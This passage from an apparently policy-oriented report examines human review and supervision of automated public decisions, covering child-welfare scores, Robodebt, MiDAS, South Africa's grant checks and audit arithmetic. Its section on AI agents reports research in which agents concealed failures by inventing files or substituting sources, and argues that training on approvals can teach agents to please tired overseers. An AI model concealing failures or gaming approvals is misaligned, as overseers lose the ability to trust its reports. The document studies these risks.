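Studies that adjust for differences between the reports are more favourable. Rittenhouse and co-workers (2026) found that the tool reduced Black-white disparities in both investigations and removals. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) summarises a Stanford study in which the tool and its accompanying policies closed 32% of the gap in investigations, although that result was not statistically significant. Staff also investigated fewer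 low-risk and more high-risk children than before. Staff seem to have kept the tool from widening the gap, and the tool may have helped them narrow it.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Before-and-after studies like these cannot fully separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this with a field experiment in a large Colorado county. Over 17 months from November 2020, they randomly assigned each household to have a score available or not, and kept that assignment if someone reported the household again. The trial covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the score if there was one, and deliberated until they agreed. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

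The researchers tracked the children through statewide hospital records. Injury-related admissions averaged 0.17 per child without the score and were 21% lower with it, though the difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of admission associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046), and the share of children with the most extreme index values was 60% lower.

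These results are impressive for an intervention that only displays a number, but they are not yet secure. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of admission in advance, but not the method of combining them or the test of extreme values. They found no significant effect on repeat reports or removals, and the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. A larger trial could easily find a smaller benefit.

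Staff who had the score investigated different families but, perhaps surprisingly, not more families overall or more with high scores. With the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it, and the children whom teams did not investigate also suffered less harm afterwards.

Grimon and Mills think that the score freed staff to focus on other information. It summarised the family's past involvement with child welfare, and the agency had deliberately left out anything about the new allegation. Teams with the score wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes showed uncertainty. The researchers could not rule out that seeing a score, whatever its value, reminded teams to think about the family's history.

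The law did not allow a trial in which the algorithm decided alone, so researchers simulated one. Investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores would have left children slightly worse off than the staff's decisions did, but the difference was not statistically significant. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families, without a clear gain in safety. The simulation supports keeping people in charge, mostly for reasons of fairness.

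The trial's results on race are weak, because it included only 170 Black children. Allegheny County's summary lists an early version of the trial among the studies showing a statistically significant fall in disparities in hospital admissions. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in that significance test, and the fall is no longer significant. The Colorado county made the score available for all children after the trial, and agencies elsewhere have adopted similar tools.

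### When staff decide before they see the score

In another Colorado county, Douglas, a similar tool had almost no effect. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings covering 207 reports. The team could see a score for some of these reports, but the study found only two decisions that a score had changed. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, it reconsidered some cuts that could have been scratches.

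The teams otherwise ignored middling scores. They accepted without question any score that agreed with their own view, but when a score disagreed, they looked for reasons why the tool might be wrong. Some of these reasons were good, such as that the tool did not take the current allegation into account. But the staff knew little about how the tool worked.

Douglas County had told staff to look at the score only after an initial discussion and assessment. Judging first protected their independence, but by then they had little use for the score. In the other Colorado county, teams saw the score before deliberating. The timing could explain part of the difference between the counties, but the Douglas recordings were also made soon after the tool was introduced, when staff had little experience with it.

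*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a third trial, in which supervisors in Northampton County received scores for a random selection of 4,752 child referrals. When supervisors had a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities. Foster care is a much more drastic step than a home visit, so a falsely high score could do more damage in Northampton County than in Colorado.

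### Three cases of weak review

Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who reports domestic violence will be attacked again. A police officer completes a questionnaire, largely from an interview with her, and the resulting risk level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. According to a 2024 New York Times investigation by Satariano and Toll Pifarré, they accept the system's rating about 95% of the time. The reporters also found that in 55 of 98 killings that a judicial body had reviewed, VioGén had rated the woman's risk as low or negligible.

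Those 55 deaths show how much depends on the officer noticing what the questionnaire missed, and the officer's main evidence is the interview that has just produced the score. The scores could still be useful, because if most women receive a low rating, many of the deaths will be among them even if each woman's risk really is lower. In January 2025, Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which removed the lowest risk level.

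Poland began profiling unemployed people in 2014. A job centre clerk asked each person a set of questions and entered the answers, and the system assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. People with the third profile, whom the system judged furthest from finding work, could get very little. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The foundation attributed this to a lack of time, fear of criticism from superiors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis of the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it in 2019.

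The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check. Non-Dutch nationality was one of the factors that raised the risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials were not told why the model had given a family a high score. They therefore couldn't check whether the reason was a good one. They knew only that something was supposed to be wrong, and someone who looks long enough at a complicated claim will usually find a missing signature or a miscalculated hour.

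The authority often reclaimed a whole year's benefit, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros, over a minor mistake. The model did not cause this rule, and showing officials a better explanation would not have changed it, but the model did affect which families the rule ruined.

The families bore most of the consequences. Tens of thousands of parents were harmed, and many lost their savings, jobs or homes. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte, the prime minister, won the election two months later and stayed in office. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality data, and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The tax authority has stopped using the model, and the state has set up a large compensation scheme, which has been slow to reach many parents.

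### What an override rate can and cannot show

An override rate depends on both the quality of the system and the attention of the reviewer. The Polish figure of 0.58% seems to suggest that clerks were inattentive, but it would be excellent if the profiles were wrong in 0.58% of cases and clerks corrected every one. Suppose that three agencies each review 10,000 decisions and override 2% of them.

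| | System's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, attentive reviewers | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, reviewers who catch only obvious errors | 2,000 | 200 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Poor system, reviewers who override at random | 2,000 | 40 | 160 | 2,120 |

All three could truthfully report the same 200 overrides. A low override rate does, however, limit how many errors reviewers can have corrected, because they correct an error only by overriding the decision. Polish clerks corrected at most 58 profiles in every 10,000. If 10% of the profiles were wrong, which is only an assumption, the clerks missed at least 94% of the errors. An agency with a low override rate therefore needs independent evidence, beyond the rate itself, that its system is almost always right.

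High override rates also need careful interpretation. Douglas County's teams often departed from the score, but mostly because they had decided before seeing it. When a tool gives only a score from 1 to 20, it is unclear what counts as an override, because a score of 12, for example, doesn't correspond to a specific decision.

The override rate also depends on how researchers calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff in Allegheny County declined to investigate 34% of the reports displayed with a mandatory notice, but 29% of those that should have had the notice. Cheng and colleagues put the override rate at 21.0%, using a longer period, different exclusions and recalculated scores. Their figure includes some notices that were never displayed to staff.

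Some disagreement with automated tools never appears in an agency's records. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research in which child welfare workers got around a tool by adjusting the information they entered. A caseworker who does this may be protecting a family from a bad score, but the records will show that the caseworker agreed with the tool.

### Reviewing a summary of a crisis

Aid agencies also use review to check the information that guides a whole relief effort. GANNET SituationHub, a tool made by Data Friendly Space, uses a language model to summarise a crisis from selected documents. *Beyond the algorithm*, a 2026 practitioner account by Mahanta and Johnson, describes errors in two live deployments. Mahanta and Johnson write on behalf of the tool's makers. Their account covers crisis analysis, so it does not test whether reviewers catch a wrong decision about one household's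 eligibility.

After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the tool took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed it during a manual review, and Data Friendly Space staff removed it. The tool also once cited a UNICEF document on Myanmar but took the information from a similar one about Cameroon. An analyst who knows the country can spot both errors, but someone who checks only whether the summary is fluent and has references might miss them.

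In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the tool combined information from Gaza and the West Bank as if they were one place. This hid how severe conditions were in Gaza and misdescribed needs in the West Bank. Staff reconfigured the tool to handle each governorate separately, because editing a single report would have fixed the problem for only a day. Analysts also corrected politically loaded wording by hand and passed recurring problems to the technical team.

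That route from a reviewer's correction to a change in the system is the most useful part of the account. The Dutch officials had no comparable way to question the model. But Mahanta and Johnson don't report how many summaries staff reviewed or how many errors reached readers, and an organisation can only describe the errors it found. They also acknowledge that the propaganda got into the tool's analysis before anyone noticed it. They treat SituationHub as a working tool that is still being improved.

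### What separates the better cases from the worse

The Dutch review failed because officials had neither the reasons for a score nor another way to judge the case. Staff in Allegheny County and in the Colorado trial did not receive reasons for individual scores either, but they could judge the case because they knew roughly what went into the score and had a new allegation that the tool had not used. Dutch officials had documents to examine, but could not tell whether those documents resolved the suspicion.

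It therefore matters whether the reviewer and the tool have different information. Spanish officers and Polish clerks, unlike hotline workers, met the person concerned. But the tool scored the answers from that same meeting, so a reviewer who relied on those answers was partly checking the score against the information used to produce it.

The tasks also differed. Child protection staff were deciding whether to visit a family, a judgement they already knew how to make and could defend without the score. The Polish clerk had to justify changing an official category, and the Dutch official had to clear a family already under suspicion. Time probably helped too. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, with several people in the room. However, they hardly used the score, so having time does not guarantee that staff will pay attention to it.

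Requiring staff to justify overrides seems to deter them less than one might expect. Allegheny supervisors had to document why they were dismissing a mandatory notice, and they still dismissed many. The requirement probably deters staff less in an office where disagreement with the computer is common than in one where 99 clerks out of 100 agree with it.

None of this comes from a controlled comparison of the agencies, which differ in country, law, funding and much else. The better cases may also be unrepresentative, because an agency that opens its data to researchers or agrees to a randomised trial probably takes errors seriously. The most urgent problem for such an agency may be that new staff are replacing those who learned the job before the tool existed. It could have the new staff decide some reports without a score and discuss them with experienced colleagues, so that they too learn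 to notice when part of a family's history is missing.

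## Human on the loop: supervising a system that decides

Hotline staff in Allegheny County could catch a wrong score because they had the call and the family's records in front of them. Someone who supervises a system that decides on its own has neither. At the flood agency, the supervisor sees only the number of payments (6,000), refusals (4,000) and complaints, and will miss a wrong decision unless it shows up in those counts or the supervisor looks for it.

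*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides supervision into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means comparing what a system does with a benchmark, such as an error threshold or a legal standard. Intervention ranges from correcting one output to halting the process or redesigning the system.

### Measures, alarms and complaints

Processing time, cost per case and money recovered are the easiest things to measure. Correctness is much harder, especially for refusals, because the agency doesn't see what happens to the households it turns away. A later fraud check may find some wrongful grants, so an error rate based on known errors will miss a larger share of wrongful refusals than of wrongful grants, and a manager can lower it by refusing more people.

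Alarms alert the supervisor when a number moves outside its usual range, and someone has to choose the range. Suppose the 10,000 flood households live in 40 districts of 250, and the system normally refuses 100 households in each. Chance will typically move that figure by about 8 in either direction (the standard deviation is √(250 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 7.7). An alarm set at 116 refusals will go off without a fault in about one district per run. At 124 refusals, false alarms almost stop. But if a fault wrongly refuses 20 extra households in one district, the alarm set at 116 has about a 70% chance of going off, and the one set at 124 has about a 33% chance.

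This kind of alarm also needs a period when the system worked properly, for comparison. A fault that has been there since the first day is already part of the usual range.

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, but they come only from people who are able to complain. If 2% of wrongly refused families in emergency shelters complain, 40 wrongful refusals will produce less than one complaint on average. At that rate, a supervisor who waits for ten similar complaints before investigating will start only after about 500 wrongful refusals. It is better to find the cause of one well-founded complaint and search for other cases with the same cause.

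### How an average hides a small group

Suppose 2% of the flood applicants, or 200 households, live in caravans. The software treats a missing property record as proof that a household had no home to lose, so it wrongly decides 20% of this group's cases, which is 40 households or 0.4% of all cases. Fixing the fault would raise overall accuracy from 89% to 89.4%, a change too small for a supervisor to notice on a chart.

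A random audit can easily miss the fault too. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that none of n randomly chosen files contains it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 300 files, the chance that the auditors find none of these errors is 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 30%. The chance that they find exactly one is 36%. That error would be among about 33 errors of all kinds, since the system is wrong in 11% of cases, and the auditors would have little reason to single it out.

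An audit of 50 caravan households would find ten such errors on average, and the chance of finding none is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. A random audit of the whole caseload would need about 2,500 files to include that many caravan households. Checking 14 caravan households gives a 95% chance of finding the fault at least once, the same as checking 748 files from the whole caseload.

The agency may not think to check caravan cases separately, but it can divide cases by whatever its records contain, such as housing type, language, district, missing documents or stated reason for refusal. Fourteen files from each of 30 groups would make 420 files, which would take 105 hours to review at fifteen minutes each. The auditors should record the cause of each error as well as the number of errors, because a system that is wrong in 11% of cases will produce some errors in nearly every group.

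Errors can also exist when an audit finds none. As a rule of thumb, if auditors find no errors of a particular kind in n files, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For 300 files that is 1%, or 100 flood households.

### Pausing and reversing

A supervisor whose only control is an off switch will hesitate to use it. Stopping the whole flood programme over a suspicion about 200 households would delay money for 6,000 others. Smaller controls make it easier to act early. The supervisor could hold back refusals while payments continue, stop decisions for one group, or return to an earlier version of the software. Holding back a refusal has a drawback, because a family may need the letter before it can complain or apply elsewhere, but a short delay is usually better than a wrong answer.

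How easily an agency can reverse decisions in bulk depends on what it stored when it made them. If it kept the reason for each refusal, one search will find every household refused for lack of a property record. Otherwise staff may have to reopen all 4,000 refusals, which would take 1,000 hours at fifteen minutes each. If the search finds 80 caravan households, 40 of them wrongly refused, the agency can check all 80 in 20 hours or pay them all without checking. Paying everyone makes sense if the need is urgent and a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful grant.

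### Robodebt: years of warnings

Australia's Robodebt scheme was supposed to recover overpaid social security. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the yearly income in their tax records. When these did not match and the person did not supply evidence such as payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and claim benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing.

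Before Robodebt, officials investigated such mismatches themselves, sometimes by asking the employer. The scheme left that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from years earlier.

An audit that checked only the arithmetic would have passed almost every file, because the software did the division correctly. The auditor also had to ask whether the person had earned the averaged amount in that fortnight, and whether the law accepted an average as proof. A single error rate would not mean much either, because averaging alone was not a lawful basis for any of the debts, even those that may have been roughly right.

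The government had been warned. Departmental lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals set aside debts based on averaging, but the government neither challenged those rulings nor applied them to everyone else. It did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case.

By then the scheme had run for about four years. According to The New Daily (2026), it had wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, and some went without food or took their own lives. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that the government twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later led a class action, for more than A$14,000.

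The government refunded or cancelled the debts and in 2022 paid about A$112 million under a first settlement. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in 2023 that officials had given "little thought" to the scheme's effect on recipients (quoted in The Daily Aus, *Govt makes $475 million settlement for Robodebt victims*). The claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement in 2024, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

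About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, which averages A$3,800 each. Although the government had sent out debts automatically, victims had to register to claim compensation, and anyone who missed the deadline gets nothing from the new settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments. People who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

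The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, The New Daily reports. Officials have faced milder consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025.

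### MiDAS: fraud findings without an investigator

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud with MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which began comparing claims with employers' records in October 2013. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with a ten-day deadline, often through an online account that the person had no reason to open once their benefits had ended. If the claimant did not reply, the system could issue a fraud finding with no official involved. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the agency collected it from wages and tax refunds.

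The agency later re-examined its findings. Robert Charette reported in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong (roughly 34,000 accusations), compared with 44% of the 22,589 that had some human involvement (roughly 10,000).

Cases with some human involvement had a much lower error rate, but that involvement may not have caused all of the difference. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and staff may have received the ones with better evidence. An error rate of 44% is still very high for accusations of fraud, so "some human involvement" may often have meant very little.

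A simple audit would have been enough to reveal the problem. If an auditor had properly checked three automated findings at random, the chance that all three were correct would have been about one in 300. The system nevertheless issued such findings for almost two years. Claimants' lawyers saw the same pattern in case after case, and some claimants sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped the fully automated findings that year.

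The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. The governor's administration removed the agency's director in 2017. Some claimants had already lost wages, credit or a home by the time they got their refund.

### South Africa: refusals that kept the grant within budget

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who could not support themselves. From April 2022, people could apply only online, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) relied on two automated checks. It searched government databases for signs of other support, and it asked banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month. SASSA refused applicants whose total was above the income threshold, now R624. In *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026),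 the legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out that a deposit might be a loan or money for somebody else.

The grant's scale makes even a small error rate serious. In March 2023, 14 million people applied and SASSA approved 8.3 million, while the government itself estimated that 18.3 million qualified. These figures come from *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the judgment in a case that a think tank and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, brought against the government.

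The applicants cited a 2021 estimate that the databases caused SASSA to reject 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. Researchers had inferred this from officials' remarks that the unemployment data were one to two years old, so the estimate is rough, and it predates the stricter 2022 rules. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that on appeal the applicants gave a database error rate of 33% and called this and the 99% rejection rate on internal appeals a "massive red flag".

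In January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found both automated checks unconstitutional. The government had accepted that its databases were unreliable but continued to refuse people because of them, and argued that applicants should update the records themselves. Twala found that the checks served to reduce the number of recipients and save money. Each month, 10% to 15% of approved applicants also did not receive their payment.

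The court ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA offices, count only money received regularly as income or financial support, and let people submit new evidence on appeal. It also made the government pay the applicants' legal costs, but it did not order back payments to people whom SASSA had wrongly refused.

The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyer acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal. He also told the judges that 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, now R370 a month,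 and the government has extended it to March 2028.

The claim of paralysis can be checked with arithmetic. In March 2023 SASSA did not approve 5.7 million applications. Reviewing each for three minutes would take 285,000 hours, or about 1,900 officials working 150 hours that month. At fifteen minutes each, it would take 9,500 officials. Assuming an official costs R40,000 a month, the reviews would cost R76 million or R380 million, compared with about R2.9 billion in grants at the old rate of R350. Careful review of every refusal would be a large new operation. But SASSA could first ask the applicant by message what the R700 deposit was for, and have officials review only the cases where the answer might change the decision.

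### Errors that look like success

Each of these faults improved a figure that managers wanted to improve. Robodebt issued debts that the government had counted on as savings. MiDAS produced penalties that went into a state fund, which grew from a few million dollars in 2011 to more than $100 million by 2016. South Africa's Treasury reduced the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion after approvals fell.

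A supervisor watching such figures could mistake a fault for good performance. Better statistics would not have been enough, because the Australian and South African governments knew about the problem and continued anyway. It would probably help if someone outside the part of government that benefits from refusals could suspend them, and if a decision were required within a fixed time whenever a tribunal or an audit found an error that other cases might share. Michigan's agency made a more basic mistake when it let a computer accuse tens of thousands of people before anyone had checked whether it could recognise fraud.

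### A system that may not refuse anyone alone

An agency can also limit in advance what the system may do. For example, it could let the software approve a case or queue it for a person, but never refuse it. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a version for humanitarian aid in which software ranks households and plans the queue, while people judge and can veto. The ranking is meant to reflect the values of people from many cultures, but the model has so far been trained only on synthetic data, so it provides no evidence on how well the rule works for real households.

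The argument for such a rule is that targeting often excludes people who qualify. Nowak cites Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In the rural evaluation, it missed 53% of them. A test based on household characteristics would have missed about 37%, but it required a registry that Togo did not have. The phone data were slightly better than the government's geographic alternatives, which would have missed between 55% and 67%.

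In the flood example, the rule would let the system pay 6,000 households immediately, including the 300 that don't qualify, and send the other 4,000 to officials. If the officials can handle 100 cases a day, the last family will spend 40 working days, or eight weeks, in the school hall with no money, which is much the same as being refused. If the budget is fixed, it may run out before officials reach that family, leaving it with nothing even though no one rejected it.

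A deadline would stop households from waiting so long that they are in effect refused, but only if the agency has enough staff. Suppose it pays every household that officials have not reached after ten days. Officials will have reviewed 1,000 cases, and if the other 3,000 are typical, the agency will pay 600 entitled households and 2,400 that do not qualify. To justify this, it would have to regard a wrongful refusal as more than four times as bad as a wrongful grant. A small provisional payment for food would be easier to justify than the full grant.

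The rule also does not ensure that officials judge cases well. If they refuse every case the system did not approve, much as Polish job centre clerks almost always accepted their computer's profiles, the rule will only delay the same refusals.

### Agreeing on a trigger before the disaster

In anticipatory humanitarian aid, people make the funding decision in advance, when they are under less pressure. Governments, aid agencies and forecasters agree which forecast will release money, how much and for what. When the forecast crosses the threshold, the money goes out without another meeting on whether the situation is bad enough.

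Before the 2020 floods on Bangladesh's Jamuna river, the United Nations and its partners used a ten-day forecast to start preparations and a five-day forecast to release funds. The World Food Programme then sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not receive the money. The two groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed.

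People still have to choose how uncertain a forecast they will act on. If a payment costs C and prevents harm worth L, it is worth making when the probability p of a flood satisfies

p > C/L

If the money is wasted when no flood comes, a $50 payment that prevents $150 of flood harm is worthwhile when the chance of a flood is above one in three. But a poor household will still spend the money on food or rent. If that spending is worth $30, the break-even probability falls to one in six, because 150p + 30(1 − p) must exceed 50. Aid agencies that worry mainly about false alarms may therefore require too high a probability of flooding before they pay.

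A forecast determines when and where the agency pays, but not which families it pays. Someone has to prepare the household list, and a family missing from it gets no money even if the forecast is accurate. The river can also flood somewhere the forecast did not cover, so the agency needs a way to release money when people there report flooding but the trigger has not been met. It should change the threshold only between flood seasons, so that a manager who is short of money cannot raise it the week before a flood.

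### When the system is an agent

All of these systems apply rules or produce scores, and a supervisor can at least list the possible outputs. An AI agent, usually built on a language model, chooses and carries out a series of steps. To handle a flood claim, it might read the form, search a property register, compare photographs, email the applicant and prepare the payment.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents causes overseers to lose effective control even when they keep formal control. They assume that checking only final outputs will miss errors, so someone must follow the steps. But an agent produces plans, searches and messages faster than a person can read them. The overseer gets tired of approving requests and begins to accept plans that merely sound sensible. Overseers also do less of the underlying work, so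 they lose the skill to recognise mistakes.

The volume alone makes step-by-step approval unrealistic. If each of the 10,000 claims takes 30 steps, reviewing all 300,000 steps at ten seconds each would take 833 hours, compared with 500 hours for a three-minute review of every file. Leaving the steps unreviewed is also risky. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected later, only 74% of claims will be free of errors.

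Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. If developers train an agent using approvals as a sign of success, a tired overseer's approvals can teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes further careless approvals more likely. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by inventing files or replacing a source they could not reach with another.

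*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence about agents comes from software developers. It does not show that benefits supervisors lose their skills at the same rate. One study it cites found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that finding has little bearing on supervisors' skills. Still, the paper's argument fits the evidence from child welfare, where newer workers followed the scores more closely than colleagues who had made decisions without scores.

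One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users judge a search engine's results themselves, whereas an agent acts on its own conclusions. They answer the suggestion that more reliable agents will need less supervision by arguing that training on human approval can reward an agent for pleasing an inattentive overseer. Neither reply rules out agents so reliable that supervisors rarely need to act. Even then, a supervisor who sees one serious error a year will find it harder to stay alert than one who sees an error every day.

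Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting agents do routine work within fixed limits, grouping related actions for review, and making overseers regularly do the task unaided. Other remedies do not depend on the overseer being alert at the time, such as rotating staff, comparing the agent's account of its work with the raw log, and planting known errors to see whether anyone finds them. The agency could, for instance, run a copy of the flood system with the caravan fault added and time how long the supervisor takes to notice. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for approvals that become faster while the work stays as complex, but warn that managers could misuse such data to judge staff performance.

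### Oversight in layers

Gaube and colleagues published their framework before this argument about agents appeared, but its layers of oversight offer a partial answer. Real-time overseers stop or correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the model or change the work around it. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct one report, a developer might notice that the model's accuracy is falling, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand retraining.

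At the flood agency, a duty officer could pause refusals during a run, a data team could audit each group every week, and an outside inspector could order the agency to reopen cases. Following an agent step by step is difficult mainly for the duty officer, because the data team can take a day over one claim and start from the applicant's documents instead of the agent's summary.

Layers of oversight work much better when they fail independently. If three layers each have a 30% chance of missing the caravan fault, independently of one another, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. If all three rely on the same random audit of 300 files, the chance that all three miss it is still 30%. The data team should therefore draw its own sample by group, and the inspector should talk to families who were refused, including some who never complained.

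The framework came out of a research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues do not test whether adding layers reduces harm. Layers can also leave everyone assuming that someone else is checking. A weekly audit finds an error after the family has received the letter. The agency should therefore let an agent act alone only where the agency can quickly undo the action.

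## Choosing which cases a person sees

Most agencies can have a person judge only some of their cases, so a sorting rule decides which ones. Even skilled officials can't help a family hit by a flood if its file never reaches them. The rule may use the system's confidence, an estimate of when people do better than the system, the type of outcome, or a record that someone is vulnerable. Every rule leaves some errors in cases that no person reviews.

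### Confidence thresholds

With a confidence threshold, the system scores its confidence in each output from 0 to 1 and sends anything below a cut-off to a person. This works only if lower-scored outputs are more likely to be wrong. In a well-calibrated system, for example, about 90% of the outputs scored at 0.9 are right. An agency can check this only with cases whose correct outcome it knows.

Even a perfectly calibrated system makes errors above the cut-off. If the flood system scores 5,000 cases at 0.97, about 150 of those decisions are wrong, and no official reviews them. Some of these errors have a systematic cause. The flood software's fault with caravan households, for instance, could produce a wrongful refusal with a score of 0.99. Raising the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.95 could send officials hundreds more doubtful cases and still miss this one, so the agency also has to audit some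 high-scoring cases, at random or by group.

The number of cases below the cut-off depends on technical choices that a manager may never hear about. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke tested eight configurations, which differed in such things as the instructions and whether the model reasoned before answering. All eight matched human coders' labels between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each, sending every output with a score below 0.99 to a person. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

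| | Default configuration | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the human coding | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Matching labels among the outputs not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |

These figures imply that reviewers would see about two-thirds of the mismatched labels under the default configuration, but less than 2% of them with step-by-step reasoning. If the flood agency switched to step-by-step reasoning, its review queue could shrink from 3,600 files to 90 while the system remained about as accurate, and a manager might well mistake the shorter queue for progress.

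The cause may be partly technical, because when the model reasons first, Yorke's method may take the score from a point before the final answer, and that score may not measure confidence in the answer. The experiment also covered only one task and one model from 2024, and nobody reviewed the selected outputs. Still, it shows that "a person checks uncertain cases" is an incomplete description unless the agency also says how it measures uncertainty and how many cases that method selects for review.

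Another possible rule is to run several configurations of a model and have a person review the cases they label differently. In Yorke's experiment, eight configurations of one model disagreed on 291 questions. They agreed on the other 908, but for 191 of those their label differed from the human coders' label. The coders could be wrong too. They filed one MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three configurations filed it under social welfare, and either seems reasonable. But configurations of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

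### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold considers only how likely the system is to be wrong, when the agency also needs to know whether a person would do better. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), called their alternative "learning to defer". An algorithm learns from past cases which ones to decide itself and which to pass to a person. In simplified form, it passes on a case if

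m − h > k

where m is the chance that the system is wrong about that kind of case, h is the chance that the official is wrong, and k is the cost of a review, expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error.

Suppose the flood system is wrong about 20% of claims from farms, while officials are wrong about 18%, because the rules on barns are confusing. For claims from basement flats, the system is wrong about 12% and officials about 2%. A confidence threshold would send the farm claims to officials first, since the system's confidence in them is lower. A deferral algorithm would send the flat claims first, because officials prevent ten errors per hundred claims there, compared with two for farms.

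To learn this, the algorithm needs past files that include the system's output, an official's decision and the correct answer. Agencies rarely have the correct answer for many files. If they use old official decisions instead, the officials will appear never to make mistakes, and the data won't show errors that officials and the system both made. The estimate of h also goes out of date when experienced staff leave. The algorithm can itself make the estimate wrong by sending officials more difficult files, since an official who is accurate with 20 a day may be much less accurate with 80.

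### Outcomes and vulnerability flags

An agency can also choose cases for human review by their outcome, which doesn't require a score. If only officials may refuse a flood grant, a person sees every application the system would have wrongly refused, but none that it wrongly grants. The rule also misses errors that aren't formal refusals. A household might get a grant for only half its damage, or abandon the form at a question about a lost document and never receive a decision. An agency under pressure could also relabel doubtful claims as "incomplete", which would remove them from the officials' queue without helping the claimants.

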